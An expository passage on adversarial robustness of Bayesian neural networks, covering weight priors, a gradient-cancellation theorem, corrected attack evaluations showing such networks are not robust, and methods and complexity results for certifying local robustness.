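The usual prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Its density is proportional to exp(−‖w‖²/(2s²)), so by Bayes' rule

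−log p(w | D) = −log p(D | w) + ‖w‖²/(2s²) + constant.

The most probable weight setting therefore minimises the training loss plus a penalty on the squared norm, as in weight decay. Halving s quadruples the penalty.

A Gaussian prior has the same rescaling problem as the norm. The single-unit networks with w = v = 1 and with w = 10, v = 0.1 compute the same function, but the prior density with s = 1 is about 2 × 10²¹ times as high at the first setting. The distribution over functions that a prior implies also depends on the architecture. If a network adds up n ReLU units and all its weights have a prior standard deviation of 1, its output at x = 1 has a variance of n/2. The output's standard deviation is then about 7 with 100 units and 71 with 10,000, so people usually narrow the prior as layers get wider.

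Averaging weights is also different from averaging functions. Suppose a network has two ReLU units with incoming and outgoing weights (w, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Together they compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. Swapping the units gives a second weight setting that computes the same function. Averaging the two settings makes every weight 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input. If the posterior puts half its probability on each setting, there is no uncertainty about the function, even though every weight has a standard deviation of 1.

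This matters for approximate posteriors because variational inference picks the member of a simple family of distributions that is closest to the posterior, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between distributions over weights. Suppose two candidates use independent Gaussians with a standard deviation of 0.1, one centered on the first setting and the other on the swapped setting. They imply the same distribution over functions, but the divergence between them is 800, whereas identical distributions have a divergence of 0.

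### Why harmful gradients might cancel

The best argument for inherent robustness concerns directions in which the training data never vary. Suppose the second input coordinate is always zero in training, and the data fix the first weight of a linear classifier at w₁ = 1. The data carry no information about the second weight, w₂, so its posterior is still the prior, here a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At the input (1, 0), moving the second coordinate by δ changes a sampled network's score from 1 to 1 + w₂δ. If δ can be anywhere from −2 to 2, an attacker who chooses it separately for each sampled network can change the decision of about 62% of them.

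The averaged decision doesn't change, however, because positive and negative values of w₂ are equally probable. The average score stays at 1, and the average probability of the original class stays above one half. Probabilistic robustness to changes in this coordinate is only 38%, but decision robustness holds. Weight decay would shrink w₂ towards zero, while the Bayesian average leaves it large in individual networks and cancels its effect on the average score.

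Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, extend this idea to very wide networks. If a network has zero loss at every point of the surface on which the data lie, the loss can't change along that surface, so its gradient is orthogonal to the surface. They show that for any such gradient at a given input, a sufficiently wide network has another weight setting that computes the same function on the surface but has the opposite gradient at that input.

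Opposite gradients need not cancel, because the posterior might favour one of them. A 2020 paper by several of the same researchers only conjectured that it favours neither. The 2022 proof uses the fact that as a network with independent Gaussian weights becomes infinitely wide, its prior over functions approaches a Gaussian process. This is a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The kernel K(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′.

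In regression, the average function under the posterior is a weighted sum over the training inputs,

m(x) = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where the coefficients aᵢ don't depend on x. Suppose K(x, xᵢ) = g(x·xᵢ) for some smooth function g, and all the data lie in a linear subspace. For a direction u orthogonal to the subspace, the derivative of the average is

Σ aᵢ g′(x·xᵢ)(u·xᵢ) = 0,

since u·xᵢ is zero for every training input. The kernels of fully connected networks also depend on the lengths of x and xᵢ, but this adds only a term proportional to u·x, which is zero as well. Bortolussi and colleagues prove a similar result for classification.

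### What the theorem assumes and leaves open

The cancellation requires an infinitely wide network, an average over the exact posterior, and data in a linear subspace. It holds for a training set of any size, but only for gradients orthogonal to the subspace. The gradient along the subspace also vanishes only if the loss is close to zero throughout the subspace, which usually requires a lot of data. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the cancellation to hold approximately for data on curved surfaces if the prediction depends mainly on nearby training points.

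The theorem also concerns only the average gradient at points in the subspace. The gradients of individual networks still vary, so the theorem doesn't imply probabilistic robustness. A zero average gradient at a point doesn't establish decision robustness either, because the average output may change further from the point, as the small ReLU network's output does around (−1, −1).

Directions within the subspace can be a more serious problem, as the earlier example of 300 orthogonal training inputs of length 30 in 900 dimensions shows. A linear score w·x with a Gaussian prior on w is already a Gaussian process, so it satisfies the theorem's assumptions without being infinitely wide. If we fit it to the labels 1 and −1 by Bayesian regression, the posterior mean of w is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, whatever the width of the prior. The posterior mean therefore has the same decision boundary as the fragile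 linear network we compared earlier, with a radius of 1.73 at every training input, although a radius of at least 15 is possible.

In this example, the gradient's component orthogonal to the training inputs is zero, as the theorem requires, but the harmful step lies within the span of those inputs. More data in that span could show which labels are correct there, but 300 points in 300 dimensions cover little of it. Averaging over the posterior therefore addresses the leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues studied, but it may not address the harmful combinations of training inputs in the results on parameter-space margins.

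### Experiments that seemed to confirm robustness

Bortolussi and colleagues tested the predicted cancellation on a toy regression problem with data on a line in the plane. They sampled weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), whose samples approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough. With 512 hidden units, the average gradient orthogonal to the line was between 0.013 and 0.048, depending on the assumed noise in the data, compared with 0.123 for the same network trained with ordinary SGD. This is good evidence that averaging reduces sensitivity in unused directions, at least in a small problem where those directions are known.

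They then trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units on images and attacked them with 15 steps of PGD, within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for FashionMNIST. The table shows percentages of test images, and the robust columns give the percentage on which the attack failed.

| Training | MNIST, clean accuracy | MNIST, robust | FashionMNIST, clean accuracy | FashionMNIST, robust |
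|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 98.4 | 33.4 | 89.1 | 41.0 |
| Variational inference | 97.4 | 50.8 | 86.2 | 58.1 |
| HMC | 91.4 | 86.4 | 82.8 | 63.9 |

HMC gave the most robust networks in this evaluation, but they lost some clean accuracy. In a separate comparison of more than 1,000 networks, more accurate HMC networks tended to be more robust, and robustness tended to increase with width. Both trends fit the theorem, which requires low loss and great width. The Bayesian networks were also more robust than the ordinary networks to ZOO, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs instead of computing them directly.

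However, the theorem itself predicts that gradient-based attacks will have little to follow, so these results depend heavily on how well the attacks worked.

### Errors in the earlier attacks

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the public code behind several claims of Bayesian robustness, including those in the 2020 and 2022 papers. They found three problems with the attacks in those two papers.

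The first was that the attacks averaged the loss gradients of the sampled networks. A Bayesian network decides from the average probability, so an attack should follow the gradient of the loss of that average. If sampled network i gives the correct class probability pᵢ, then

∇(−log average p) = Σ (pᵢ / Σ pⱼ) ∇(−log pᵢ).

The correct attack therefore gives more weight to networks that still classify the input correctly. Suppose three two-class networks give the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, and their scores are equally sensitive to the input. If we average the loss gradients, the third network contributes about ten times as much as each of the others, even though the attack has already fooled it. With the correct weights, each of the first two contributes about nine times as much as the third.

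The code also applied the softmax function twice. A Bayesian network already outputs probabilities, but the attack software treated them as raw scores. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 1 for the correct class into 0.23, and a probability of 0 into as little as 0.085. The loss therefore stays between about 1.46 and 2.46, however wrong the prediction is.

Finally, the networks' scores were so large that rounding made the gradients zero for many images. The same gradient masking made the scaled ResNets of Walter and colleagues look robust. Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while searching for adversarial examples, then tested those examples on the original network.

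With these corrections, 40 steps of PGD reduced the HMC network's accuracy on MNIST to 2.2%, compared with 97.0% in the earlier evaluation. The variational network's accuracy under attack fell from 93.8% to 0.07%. The new attack used an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3, so these figures don't directly replace the results at 0.1 in the table above. But the errors were in the attack code, so there is little reason to trust the earlier results at any distance.

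Other claims had similar problems. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed a penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust, but they computed the attack gradients from one randomly drawn network and used PGD steps far longer than the permitted distance. After corrections, accuracy under PGD at a distance of 0.16 fell from 11.4% to 4.2%. In 2018, Smith and Gal reported that a Bayesian network's uncertainty helps to detect adversarial examples. Their code computed batch normalization statistics from the test batch and clipped the comparison images so severely that they became nearly identical. With both errors fixed, detection was no better than chance.

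### Attacking the prediction and the uncertainty

Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks with four inference methods: HMC, parameter-space variational inference, Monte Carlo dropout and function-space variational inference. Parameter-space variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off units at test time and treats the resulting networks as posterior samples. Function-space variational inference compares distributions over the network's functions instead of over its weights.

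The attacker knew the whole model and could sample from its posterior. PGD ran for 40 steps with 10 posterior samples per step, and the final prediction averaged 100 samples. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in per cent. The ℓ∞ distances were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The first two columns are for a four-layer convolutional network and the last for a ResNet-18, which was too large for HMC.

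| Inference | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.3 → 6.7 | – |
| Parameter-space variational | 99.2 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 94.8 → 5.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4 → 0.5 | 93.0 → 5.4 | 94.1 → 4.2 |
| Function-space variational | 99.3 → 0.6 | 92.6 → 5.5 | 93.5 → 5.2 |
| Ordinary network | 99.3 → 1.1 | 92.3 → 8.0 | 93.5 → 4.7 |

Every network did worse than random guessing under attack, and none of the Bayesian methods had a meaningful advantage over ordinary training. Feng and colleagues found no significant difference at smaller distances either. The function-space network looked more robust under a weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step using only the sign of each gradient coordinate. Its accuracy on MNIST was 42% under FGSM and 0.6% under PGD.

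A Bayesian network might still be useful if it were more uncertain about attacked inputs than clean ones. In their second task, Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and attacked images, let the network reject the ones it was most uncertain about, and averaged its accuracy on the rest over many rejection thresholds. A perfect detector would score 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and the worst possible detector 12.5%. One attack first caused a misclassification and then lowered the network's uncertainty. On MNIST, it reduced the scores of the three approximate methods to between 17.5% and 27.3%. HMC scored 60.2%, slightly better than random rejection, but only 41.3% on FashionMNIST.

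The third task was to recognise images from a different dataset, such as clothing images given to a digit classifier. The attacker altered only the clothing images to make the network more certain about them, which caused it to reject the digits instead. Average accuracy fell from about 84% to between 15% and 20% for the approximate methods, and to 47% for HMC. These two tasks test uncertainty estimates rather than local robustness, but they suggest that HMC's uncertainty is harder to manipulate than that of the approximate methods.

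### Whether the theorem survives

Feng and colleagues dispute the experiments that seemed to confirm the practical importance of the gradient-cancellation theorem, but not the theorem's mathematics. The successful attacks don't contradict the theorem, because the attacked networks don't satisfy its conditions.

Their HMC network had about 100,000 parameters, so it was far from infinitely wide. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST images and used 100 posterior samples after discarding the first 100, so the samples may not represent the exact posterior well. (The paper's appendix lists this network's clean accuracy as about 96%, but the main table lists 99.3%.) Even with perfect sampling, averaging 100 independent networks would typically leave a random gradient a tenth the size of a single network's. An attack such as FGSM ignores the size of the gradient, so what remains can be enough to guide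 it.

Real images also lie only approximately in a subspace. An ℓ∞ distance of 0.3 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 8.4, which is far too large for the gradient at one point to describe the network's behavior.

The theorem therefore still holds in an idealised limit, and it probably explains why averaging reduces gradients in the toy problem. But it is only weak evidence that a practical Bayesian network would be locally robust, and the corrected experiments are strong evidence against this at the usual attack distances. HMC takes too much computation to run on larger networks, so it is still unknown whether accurate sampling would make them more robust.

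### Networks drawn from a Gaussian prior

Another line of theory studies networks that are typical of a Gaussian prior over the weights. In 2021, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* that a network with random Gaussian weights very probably has an adversarial example close to any given input.

The linear case shows why. If w points in a random direction in d dimensions, the distance from x to the boundary, |w·x|/‖w‖, is typically about ‖x‖/√d. For an image with 784 pixels, this is about 3.6% of the image's length. The theorem extends this to bias-free ReLU networks with one output and a fixed number of layers, none of which is too narrow compared with the widest. For any fixed non-zero input and any p between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − p there is a step along the gradient that changes the sign of the output and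 has length at most

c‖x‖√(log(1/p)/d),

where c depends on the depth.

The proof shows that the gradient stays almost constant in a fairly large ball around the input, so the network behaves like a random linear function there. The constant c grows exponentially with depth, so the bound is more useful for describing how the distance shrinks with dimension than for estimating it in a particular network. Some limit on depth is necessary because sufficiently deep random networks compute an almost constant function, and so are unlikely to have adversarial examples.

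This result bears on weight norms because narrowing the prior equally for all weights only rescales the scores and doesn't move the decision boundary. Under the prior, probabilistic robustness at the distance in the theorem is at most p.

But the theorem applies to single networks drawn from the prior, not to trained networks or averages. The average output under this prior is zero everywhere, because flipping the signs of the last layer's weights gives an equally probable network with the opposite output. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain close enough to linear to be fragile for the same reason.

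Once there are data to fit, the width of the prior can matter. Feng and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Blaas and Roberts that varied the prior's width in a three-layer network trained with variational inference. Narrow priors led to smaller Lipschitz constants and better robustness, but the networks couldn't fit the data. Wide priors had the opposite effect.

### Recent priors and defences

Newer work gives little reason to think ordinary Bayesian averaging has become more robust. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, attacked a variational Bayesian network on MNIST with 50 steps of PGD at an ℓ2 distance of 2, and its accuracy fell from 96% to 6%.

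Their defence adds the attacker to the probabilistic model. During training, it averages the likelihood of each label over altered versions of the input, drawn from a distribution of possible attacks. With a mixture of several attack types, the network had 97% clean accuracy and 70% accuracy under the same PGD attack. A Bayesian network with conventional adversarial training reached 87% and 14%, although the comparison is fairly weak because that network was trained on single-step attacks. The improvement comes from information about how the network should behave near the training inputs, not from a new prior over weights.

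*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) changes the weight prior. The weights entering each hidden unit have a fixed total variance, which a Dirichlet distribution divides among them, often unevenly, so a few weights can be large while most stay close to zero. This might help with inputs that are irrelevant to the task, because each sampled network would have small weights for them, rather than large weights that cancel only when the networks are averaged. Arnstad and colleagues report robustness under adversarial attacks, but their networks have a single hidden layer of 16 units, so it is unclear whether the benefit would carry over to image classifiers.

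Arnstad and colleagues also point out that any weight prior implies a prior over functions once the architecture is fixed. Some researchers therefore start from the functions they want. One method adjusts the weight prior until the network's functions resemble those of a chosen Gaussian process, and another penalises predictions that differ greatly from those of a simpler model. Function priors can describe behaviour in input space directly, whereas a standard deviation for the weights doesn't specify any distance between inputs. For example, under a Gaussian process with kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2r²)), function values at two inputs a distance r apart have a correlation of 0.61.

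Robustness tests of some function-space approaches have given mixed results. Feng and colleagues found function-space variational inference as fragile as the weight-space methods in their comparison. They also cite a 2018 study in which Grosse and colleagues fooled both the predictions and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier, while Bortolussi and colleagues cite other work that found Gaussian processes to be robust. Stating a prior over functions removes the ambiguity of weights, but the prior still has to favour functions whose decisions stay the same when the input moves in any direction an attacker can use.

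## What it takes to prove local robustness

Early evidence that Bayesian neural networks are robust came from failed attacks, but corrected attacks later succeeded. A proof of local robustness covers every input within the stated distance, including those no attack has tried. Certificates based on weight norms are such proofs, but they assume the same worst-case sensitivity around every input. Proving a larger radius usually requires analyzing how the network behaves around the particular input.

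A small network illustrates the main methods. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 1,

with the sign as the decision and distances measured in ℓ∞. At (1, 1) the score is 1. Lowering both coordinates by 0.5 brings it to 0, and no smaller change does, so the robustness radius is 0.5. Each layer can amplify an ℓ∞ change by a factor of at most 2, so the norm-based guarantee is 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25.

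### Propagating intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a range of possible values for every unit, one layer at a time. If each coordinate may move by up to ε from (1, 1), the first hidden unit receives a value between 2 − 2ε and 2 + 2ε, and the second receives a value between −2ε and 2ε. For ε up to 1, the ReLUs turn these ranges into [2 − 2ε, 2 + 2ε] and [0, 2ε]. The output is therefore at least

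(2 − 2ε) − 2ε − 1 = 1 − 4ε,

which proves robustness for any ε below 0.25.

At this input, intervals do no better than norms. At (1, 3), the score is 3 and the norm-based guarantee is 0.75, while intervals prove robustness at any distance below 1.25. The true radius is 1.5. The weights are the same at both inputs, but the second unit is off near (1, 3), and the intervals reflect this.

The method loses precision at (1, 1) because it treats the two hidden units as independent. The first unit has its lowest value when both coordinates are low, whereas the second has its highest value when x₁ is high and x₂ is low. No single input produces both values, but the intervals don't record which input produced which value. In a deep network, this error can build up from layer to layer.

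### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Linear relaxation keeps more of this information by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input. Suppose a ReLU receives a value t between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Then

αt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. Near (1, 1), the second unit has l = −2ε and u = 2ε, so its output is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 2ε)/2. Substituting this into the formula for f gives

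f(x) ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − ε − 1,

and the right-hand side is never less than 1 − 3ε in the permitted range. This proves robustness at any distance below 1/3. The improvement comes from cancellation between the two x₁ terms, which intervals can't represent.

The verifier α,β-CROWN builds on this idea. The α in its name is the slope of each lower line, which it adjusts by gradient steps to make the final bound as high as possible. Every permitted slope gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can make the bound looser but not wrong. In the example, the network subtracts the uncertain unit, so the lower bound uses only the upper line and there is no slope to adjust.

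If the bound is still too loose, branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases. In one case the uncertain ReLU is on, and in the other it is off:

- If it is on, f(x) = 2x₂ − 1.
- If it is off, f(x) = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

Both expressions are at least 1 − 2ε, so the two cases together prove robustness at any distance ε below 0.5, the true radius. The table shows each method's lower bound on the score, where a positive bound proves robustness.

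| Distance ε | Intervals | Linear relaxation | After one split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

A split also limits which inputs are possible, and the β part of α,β-CROWN uses this. For example, if x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, the lowest value of 2x₁ + x₂ is −3. If a split requires x₁ ≥ 0, subtracting 2x₁ can only lower the expression, and this leaves x₂, which is at least −1, so −1 is a valid lower bound. The verifier searches for the best multiple to subtract, as it does for the slopes, so it doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for every case.

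Elsaleh and colleagues describe the search as a tree. Each node fixes some ReLUs as on or off, and the verifier computes bounds for that combination. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, the verifier drops the branch. If it finds a counterexample, the search ends. Otherwise, it splits on another ReLU. Given unlimited time, such a verifier either proves robustness or finds a counterexample, so researchers call it complete.

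Finding the robustness radius takes several of these searches at different distances. Elsaleh and colleagues save work by reusing combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has already ruled out. A combination that allows no counterexample within 0.4 can't allow one within 0.3 either, although the reverse doesn't hold. In their tests, which also covered two other tasks, reuse made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

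### Why exact verification is hard

The number of cases to check can double with each uncertain ReLU, so 40 of them can produce about a trillion cases. Good bounds sometimes eliminate most of these, but probably no method is fast for every network, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. This means that a counterexample is quick to check, but an algorithm that always decided quickly whether one exists could also be used to quickly solve thousands of other problems that seem intractable.

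Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows where the difficulty comes from by turning a logical formula into a ReLU network. The formula has n true-or-false variables and m clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. The network has n inputs and 4n + 2m + 1 further units. When every input is 0 or 1, the output is the number of clauses those values satisfy. Rounding any other input to zeros and ones never lowers the output. At the centre (½, …, ½), the output is 0.

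Suppose a classifier assigns one class when this output is below m − ½ and another class otherwise. Every assignment of zeros and ones lies at ℓ∞ distance ½ from the centre. The classifier is therefore locally robust at the centre at distance ½ exactly when no assignment satisfies all the clauses. Checking the robustness of a network with about 1,200 units can be as hard as solving a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses.

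Computing the exact Lipschitz constant instead of the robustness radius is hard for the same reason. Wurm modifies the network so that its output is constant if the formula has no solution and varies if it has one. A function is constant exactly when its global Lipschitz constant is zero, so a fast algorithm for computing the Lipschitz constant would also quickly decide whether the formula has a solution. Even an algorithm guaranteed only to come within a fixed factor of the true value would do so, because it would have to distinguish zero from any positive number.

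These results concern the worst case, and trained networks don't usually encode logical puzzles. But the difficulty of verification doesn't seem to depend on very precise weights. Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no complete verifier can be fast on average for all networks, even after random noise is added to every weight and bias.

In practice, a verifier runs with a time limit, such as the five minutes per image in Le and Cao's experiments, and some inputs end up with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Wurm notes that there is an annual international competition for complete verifiers.

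### Proofs over boxes of weights

The methods so far apply to networks with fixed weights. If a Bayesian neural network's posterior is represented by a finite number of samples, as with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), one can verify each sampled network separately. If 83 of 100 equally weighted samples are proved robust, probabilistic robustness is at least 0.83. To prove decision robustness, one averages the lower bounds on the correct class's probability over the samples and checks that the result exceeds the average upper bound for every other class.

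A Gaussian posterior contains infinitely many networks, so verifying them one at a time isn't possible. Sampling can estimate how many are robust, but the bounds in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* hold only with a chosen level of confidence. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, instead prove a lower bound by verifying whole boxes of weights at once. The method has four steps:

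1. Sample a weight setting from the posterior and build a box around it, in which each weight may vary by a margin that depends on its posterior spread.
2. Propagate the box of weights and the box of inputs through the network together.
3. Keep the weight box if every possible output is acceptable.
4. Repeat with new samples, then add up the posterior probability of the boxes kept, without counting any overlap twice.

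The second step differs from ordinary interval propagation because both factors in each product can now vary. The smallest and largest products occur when each factor is at an endpoint of its range. If a weight lies between 2 and 4 and its input lies between −1 and 3, the four products of endpoints are −2, 6, −4 and 12, so the product lies between −4 and 12.

Linear relaxation also extends to this setting. Since W − 2 and z + 1 are never negative here, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives

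Wz ≥ 2z − W + 2.

At W = 3 and z = 1, the true product is 3, this bound is 1, and the interval bound is −4. The linear version usually gives tighter bounds but takes longer to compute.

A network with a single weight illustrates the fourth step. Suppose the score is wx, the posterior for w is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and x can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. The score is positive exactly when w is positive, so probabilistic robustness is 97.7%. A box of ±1.5 standard deviations around the mean runs from 0.25 to 1.75, and every weight in it gives a positive score for every allowed x. The box holds 86.6% of the posterior, which is therefore a proven lower bound on probabilistic robustness.

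In their later paper, Wicker and colleagues also compute upper bounds by looking for boxes in which every network fails. In the single-weight example, the box from −0.5 to 0 is unsafe and holds 2.1% of the posterior, so probabilistic robustness can't exceed 97.9%. For larger networks, an adversarial attack can help find unsafe boxes by producing an altered input to test. If every weight setting in a box gives an unacceptable output at that input, the box is unsafe.

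A box that fails the safety check may still be safe, since the propagated bounds may be too loose. Any posterior probability outside the safe and unsafe boxes adds to the gap between the lower and upper bounds. Wicker and colleagues point out that this gap may not close even with unlimited samples.

### The separate bound for decision robustness

For decision robustness, a box can be useful even if some of its networks fail. Wicker and colleagues find the lowest probability that any network in box Jᵢ gives the correct class anywhere in the input region. If this is pᵢ and the box has posterior probability P(Jᵢ), the averaged probability of the correct class is at least

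Σ P(Jᵢ) pᵢ.

The formula assumes that the rest of the posterior gives the correct class a probability of 0, which is the worst case. For example, suppose the boxes cover 80% of the posterior and the correct class gets a probability of at least 0.9 in all of them. The averaged probability is then at least 0.72, which proves that the decision is robust. If the boxes cover only half of the posterior, the bound is 0.45, which isn't enough by itself to prove robustness in a two-class problem, even if every network in the posterior is robust.

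The upper bound for another class comes from assuming instead that the uncovered part of the posterior gives that class a probability of 1. The decision is robust if the correct class's lower bound is higher than every other class's upper bound. Both kinds of proof therefore depend on how much of the posterior the boxes cover, but probabilistic robustness is stricter because it requires every network in a counted box to be safe.

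### Which networks have certificates

The table summarises the main classification results in the two papers. Those from 2020 are the first two. All distances are ℓ∞.

| Task | Network | What the bounds show |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical aircraft collision avoidance | One hidden layer of 512 units | Probabilistic robustness of at least 0.970 to 0.9999 for four safety properties |
| MNIST, distance 0.001 | Two hidden layers of 256 units | Probabilistic robustness above 0.9 for more than half of 100 images |
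| Horizontal aircraft collision avoidance | 40 networks, each with one hidden layer of 125 units | Probabilistic robustness above 0.98 in 74.0% of 1.8 million input regions and below 0.05 in 20.6% |
| MNIST, several distances | One hidden layer of 128 units | Average lower bound on the correct class's probability above 0.5 up to distance 0.075 |
| Two kinds of traffic sign, distance 2/255 | Convolutional network with 471,000 parameters | Correct decision certified for 53.8% of 250 images |

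In the 2020 collision-avoidance tests, linear relaxation raised one lower bound from 0.970 to 0.987 but increased the calculation time from 117 to 628 seconds. For an MNIST network with two layers of 512 units, the average lower bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. This bound is fairly tight, but it covers changes of at most 0.001 per pixel, or about a quarter of one step on the 255-step intensity scale.

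The later MNIST and traffic-sign results required special training to make the posterior easier to certify. For the traffic signs, this training reduced test accuracy from 98% to 72%, which is low for a task with only two classes. Without it, Wicker and colleagues couldn't certify any of the images they tested, because the bounds were too loose to determine whether the more accurate network was robust or fragile.

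### Why weight boxes hold so little probability

A box has to contain a useful share of the posterior but be small enough for the propagated bounds to stay tight. With many weights, these aims conflict. The following figures are illustrative calculations that assume independent Gaussian weights and a box centred on the posterior mean.

A single Gaussian weight lies within 3 standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9973. The probability that all the weights lie in the box at once is the product of their individual probabilities.

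| Half-width of the box | 1,000 weights | 10,000 weights | 100,000 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 6.7% | 2 × 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻¹¹⁷ |
| 4 standard deviations | 94% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 5 standard deviations | 99.9% | 99.4% | 94% |

Widening the box from 3 to 4 standard deviations to accommodate 10,000 weights produces intervals much wider than the range of likely outputs. Consider a unit that adds up 100 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by an independent weight with standard deviation σ. In a box of ±4σ, all 100 weights could be at their upper limits together, so the interval for the sum is ±400σ around its mean. The standard deviation of the sum is only √100 × σ = 10σ, because independent deviations mostly cancel. The interval therefore extends 40 standard deviations in each direction and includes sums that practically never occur. The next layer then starts from this inflated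 range.

Using more boxes doesn't easily solve this, because halving the range of each of 10,000 weights would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ smaller boxes. A narrow posterior helps, since ±400σ may be harmless if σ is tiny, but the Bayesian network then behaves almost like an ordinary network with fixed weights.

This arithmetic also raises a question about some published bounds. For the horizontal collision-avoidance networks, Wicker and colleagues report using five boxes with a margin of 2.5 standard deviations. With four inputs, 125 hidden units and five outputs, each network has 1,125 weights, not counting biases. If the weights are independent and Gaussian, one box holds less than a millionth of the posterior, so five boxes can't prove a probability above 0.98. For the MNIST network, which has more than 100,000 weights, one box with the same margin would hold less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the posterior.

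The boxes, or the way their probability was calculated, therefore seem to have differed from this description. The method is valid, but the numerical results for Gaussian posteriors need independent confirmation. The problem doesn't affect the HMC results, because each sampled network has its full share of the probability without a box around it.

### Larger boxes, or none

Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, also observe that small boxes give tiny lower bounds in high dimensions. They therefore enlarge each box for as long as the verifier can prove it safe. The first of their two algorithms starts with a small box around a sampled weight setting, widens it in equal steps until a check fails, and keeps the last box proved safe.

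Their second algorithm uses gradients to decide where to grow the box. Some weight changes make the output safer or don't affect it, so the box can extend further in those directions. In the single-weight example, increasing w always makes the output safer. A symmetric box of ±1.8 standard deviations holds 92.8% of the posterior, but extending only its upper end to 4 standard deviations raises this to 96.4%, close to the true value of 97.7%.

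Batten and colleagues prove that their bounds are tighter than those from boxes of fixed size, and report improvements of up to 40% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Growing the boxes lets them cover more of the weights that the verifier can certify. But interval bounds still allow all the weights to be at their extremes together, so the basic conflict remains.

*BNN-DP* avoids boxes of weights by bounding the averaged prediction directly. It relies on the weights in different layers being independent under the approximate posterior, as they are in most variational methods. One can then average over one layer at a time, starting from the output. For the last layer, with hidden values z, the method considers

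V(z) = the average of softmax(Wz + b) over that layer's weights and biases.

This is a deterministic function of z. The method bounds V above and below with piecewise linear functions, averages those bounds over the previous layer's weights, and repeats these steps layer by layer back to the input. This gives upper and lower bounds on the averaged prediction that hold throughout the input region.

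Suppose the unit with 100 inputs is the output of a two-class network, with σ = 0.1 and an average score of 3. A weight box of ±4σ gives a score between −37 and 43, a range too wide to determine the decision. But at fixed hidden values, the score is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and averaging over this distribution gives the first class a probability of about 0.93. The method still has to allow for changes in the hidden values as the input moves, and its piecewise linear bounds lose some precision there.

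On FashionMNIST, *BNN-DP* reports certified lower bounds that were on average 93% better than those of a 2021 method by Berrada and colleagues, and were computed around 1,000 times faster. That method uses optimisation rather than weight boxes, so the comparison doesn't directly measure the gain over Wicker and colleagues' method. *BNN-DP* certifies only decision robustness, so its bounds don't replace a proof of probabilistic robustness.

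### The complexity of safety under uncertain weights

Checking whether a box of weights is safe is harder than verifying one network. When the weights are fixed and we know which units are on, a ReLU network reduces to linear equations and inequalities. If the weights can vary too, the equations contain products of unknown weights and unknown unit values. Batten and colleagues say this is why exact methods based on mixed-integer linear programming, which handles linear constraints and on-off choices, don't carry over to Bayesian neural networks.

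One verification problem is to decide whether a ReLU network's output is acceptable for every weight setting in a given box and every input in a given region. Wurm proved in September 2026 that this problem is ∀ℝ-complete, which means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution. Researchers generally believe that such problems are harder than those in NP and co-NP, but nobody has proved it.

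The proof translates a system of equations into a network. The network checks equations of the form a + b = c by adding, and those of the form a × b = 1 by multiplying a unit's value by an uncertain weight. Its output is zero if the weights solve all the equations and positive otherwise, so it is positive throughout the box exactly when the box contains no solution.

The input in this construction is a single fixed point, so the difficulty comes entirely from the weights, and shrinking the input region doesn't remove it. Narrowing the weight box doesn't remove it either, since the result still holds when the permitted variation shrinks as any fixed power of the number of parameters. Even without ReLUs, finding a weight setting and an input that produce a forbidden output is as hard as solving a general polynomial system. If the weights are fixed and there are no activation functions, the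 same question is an easy linear program.

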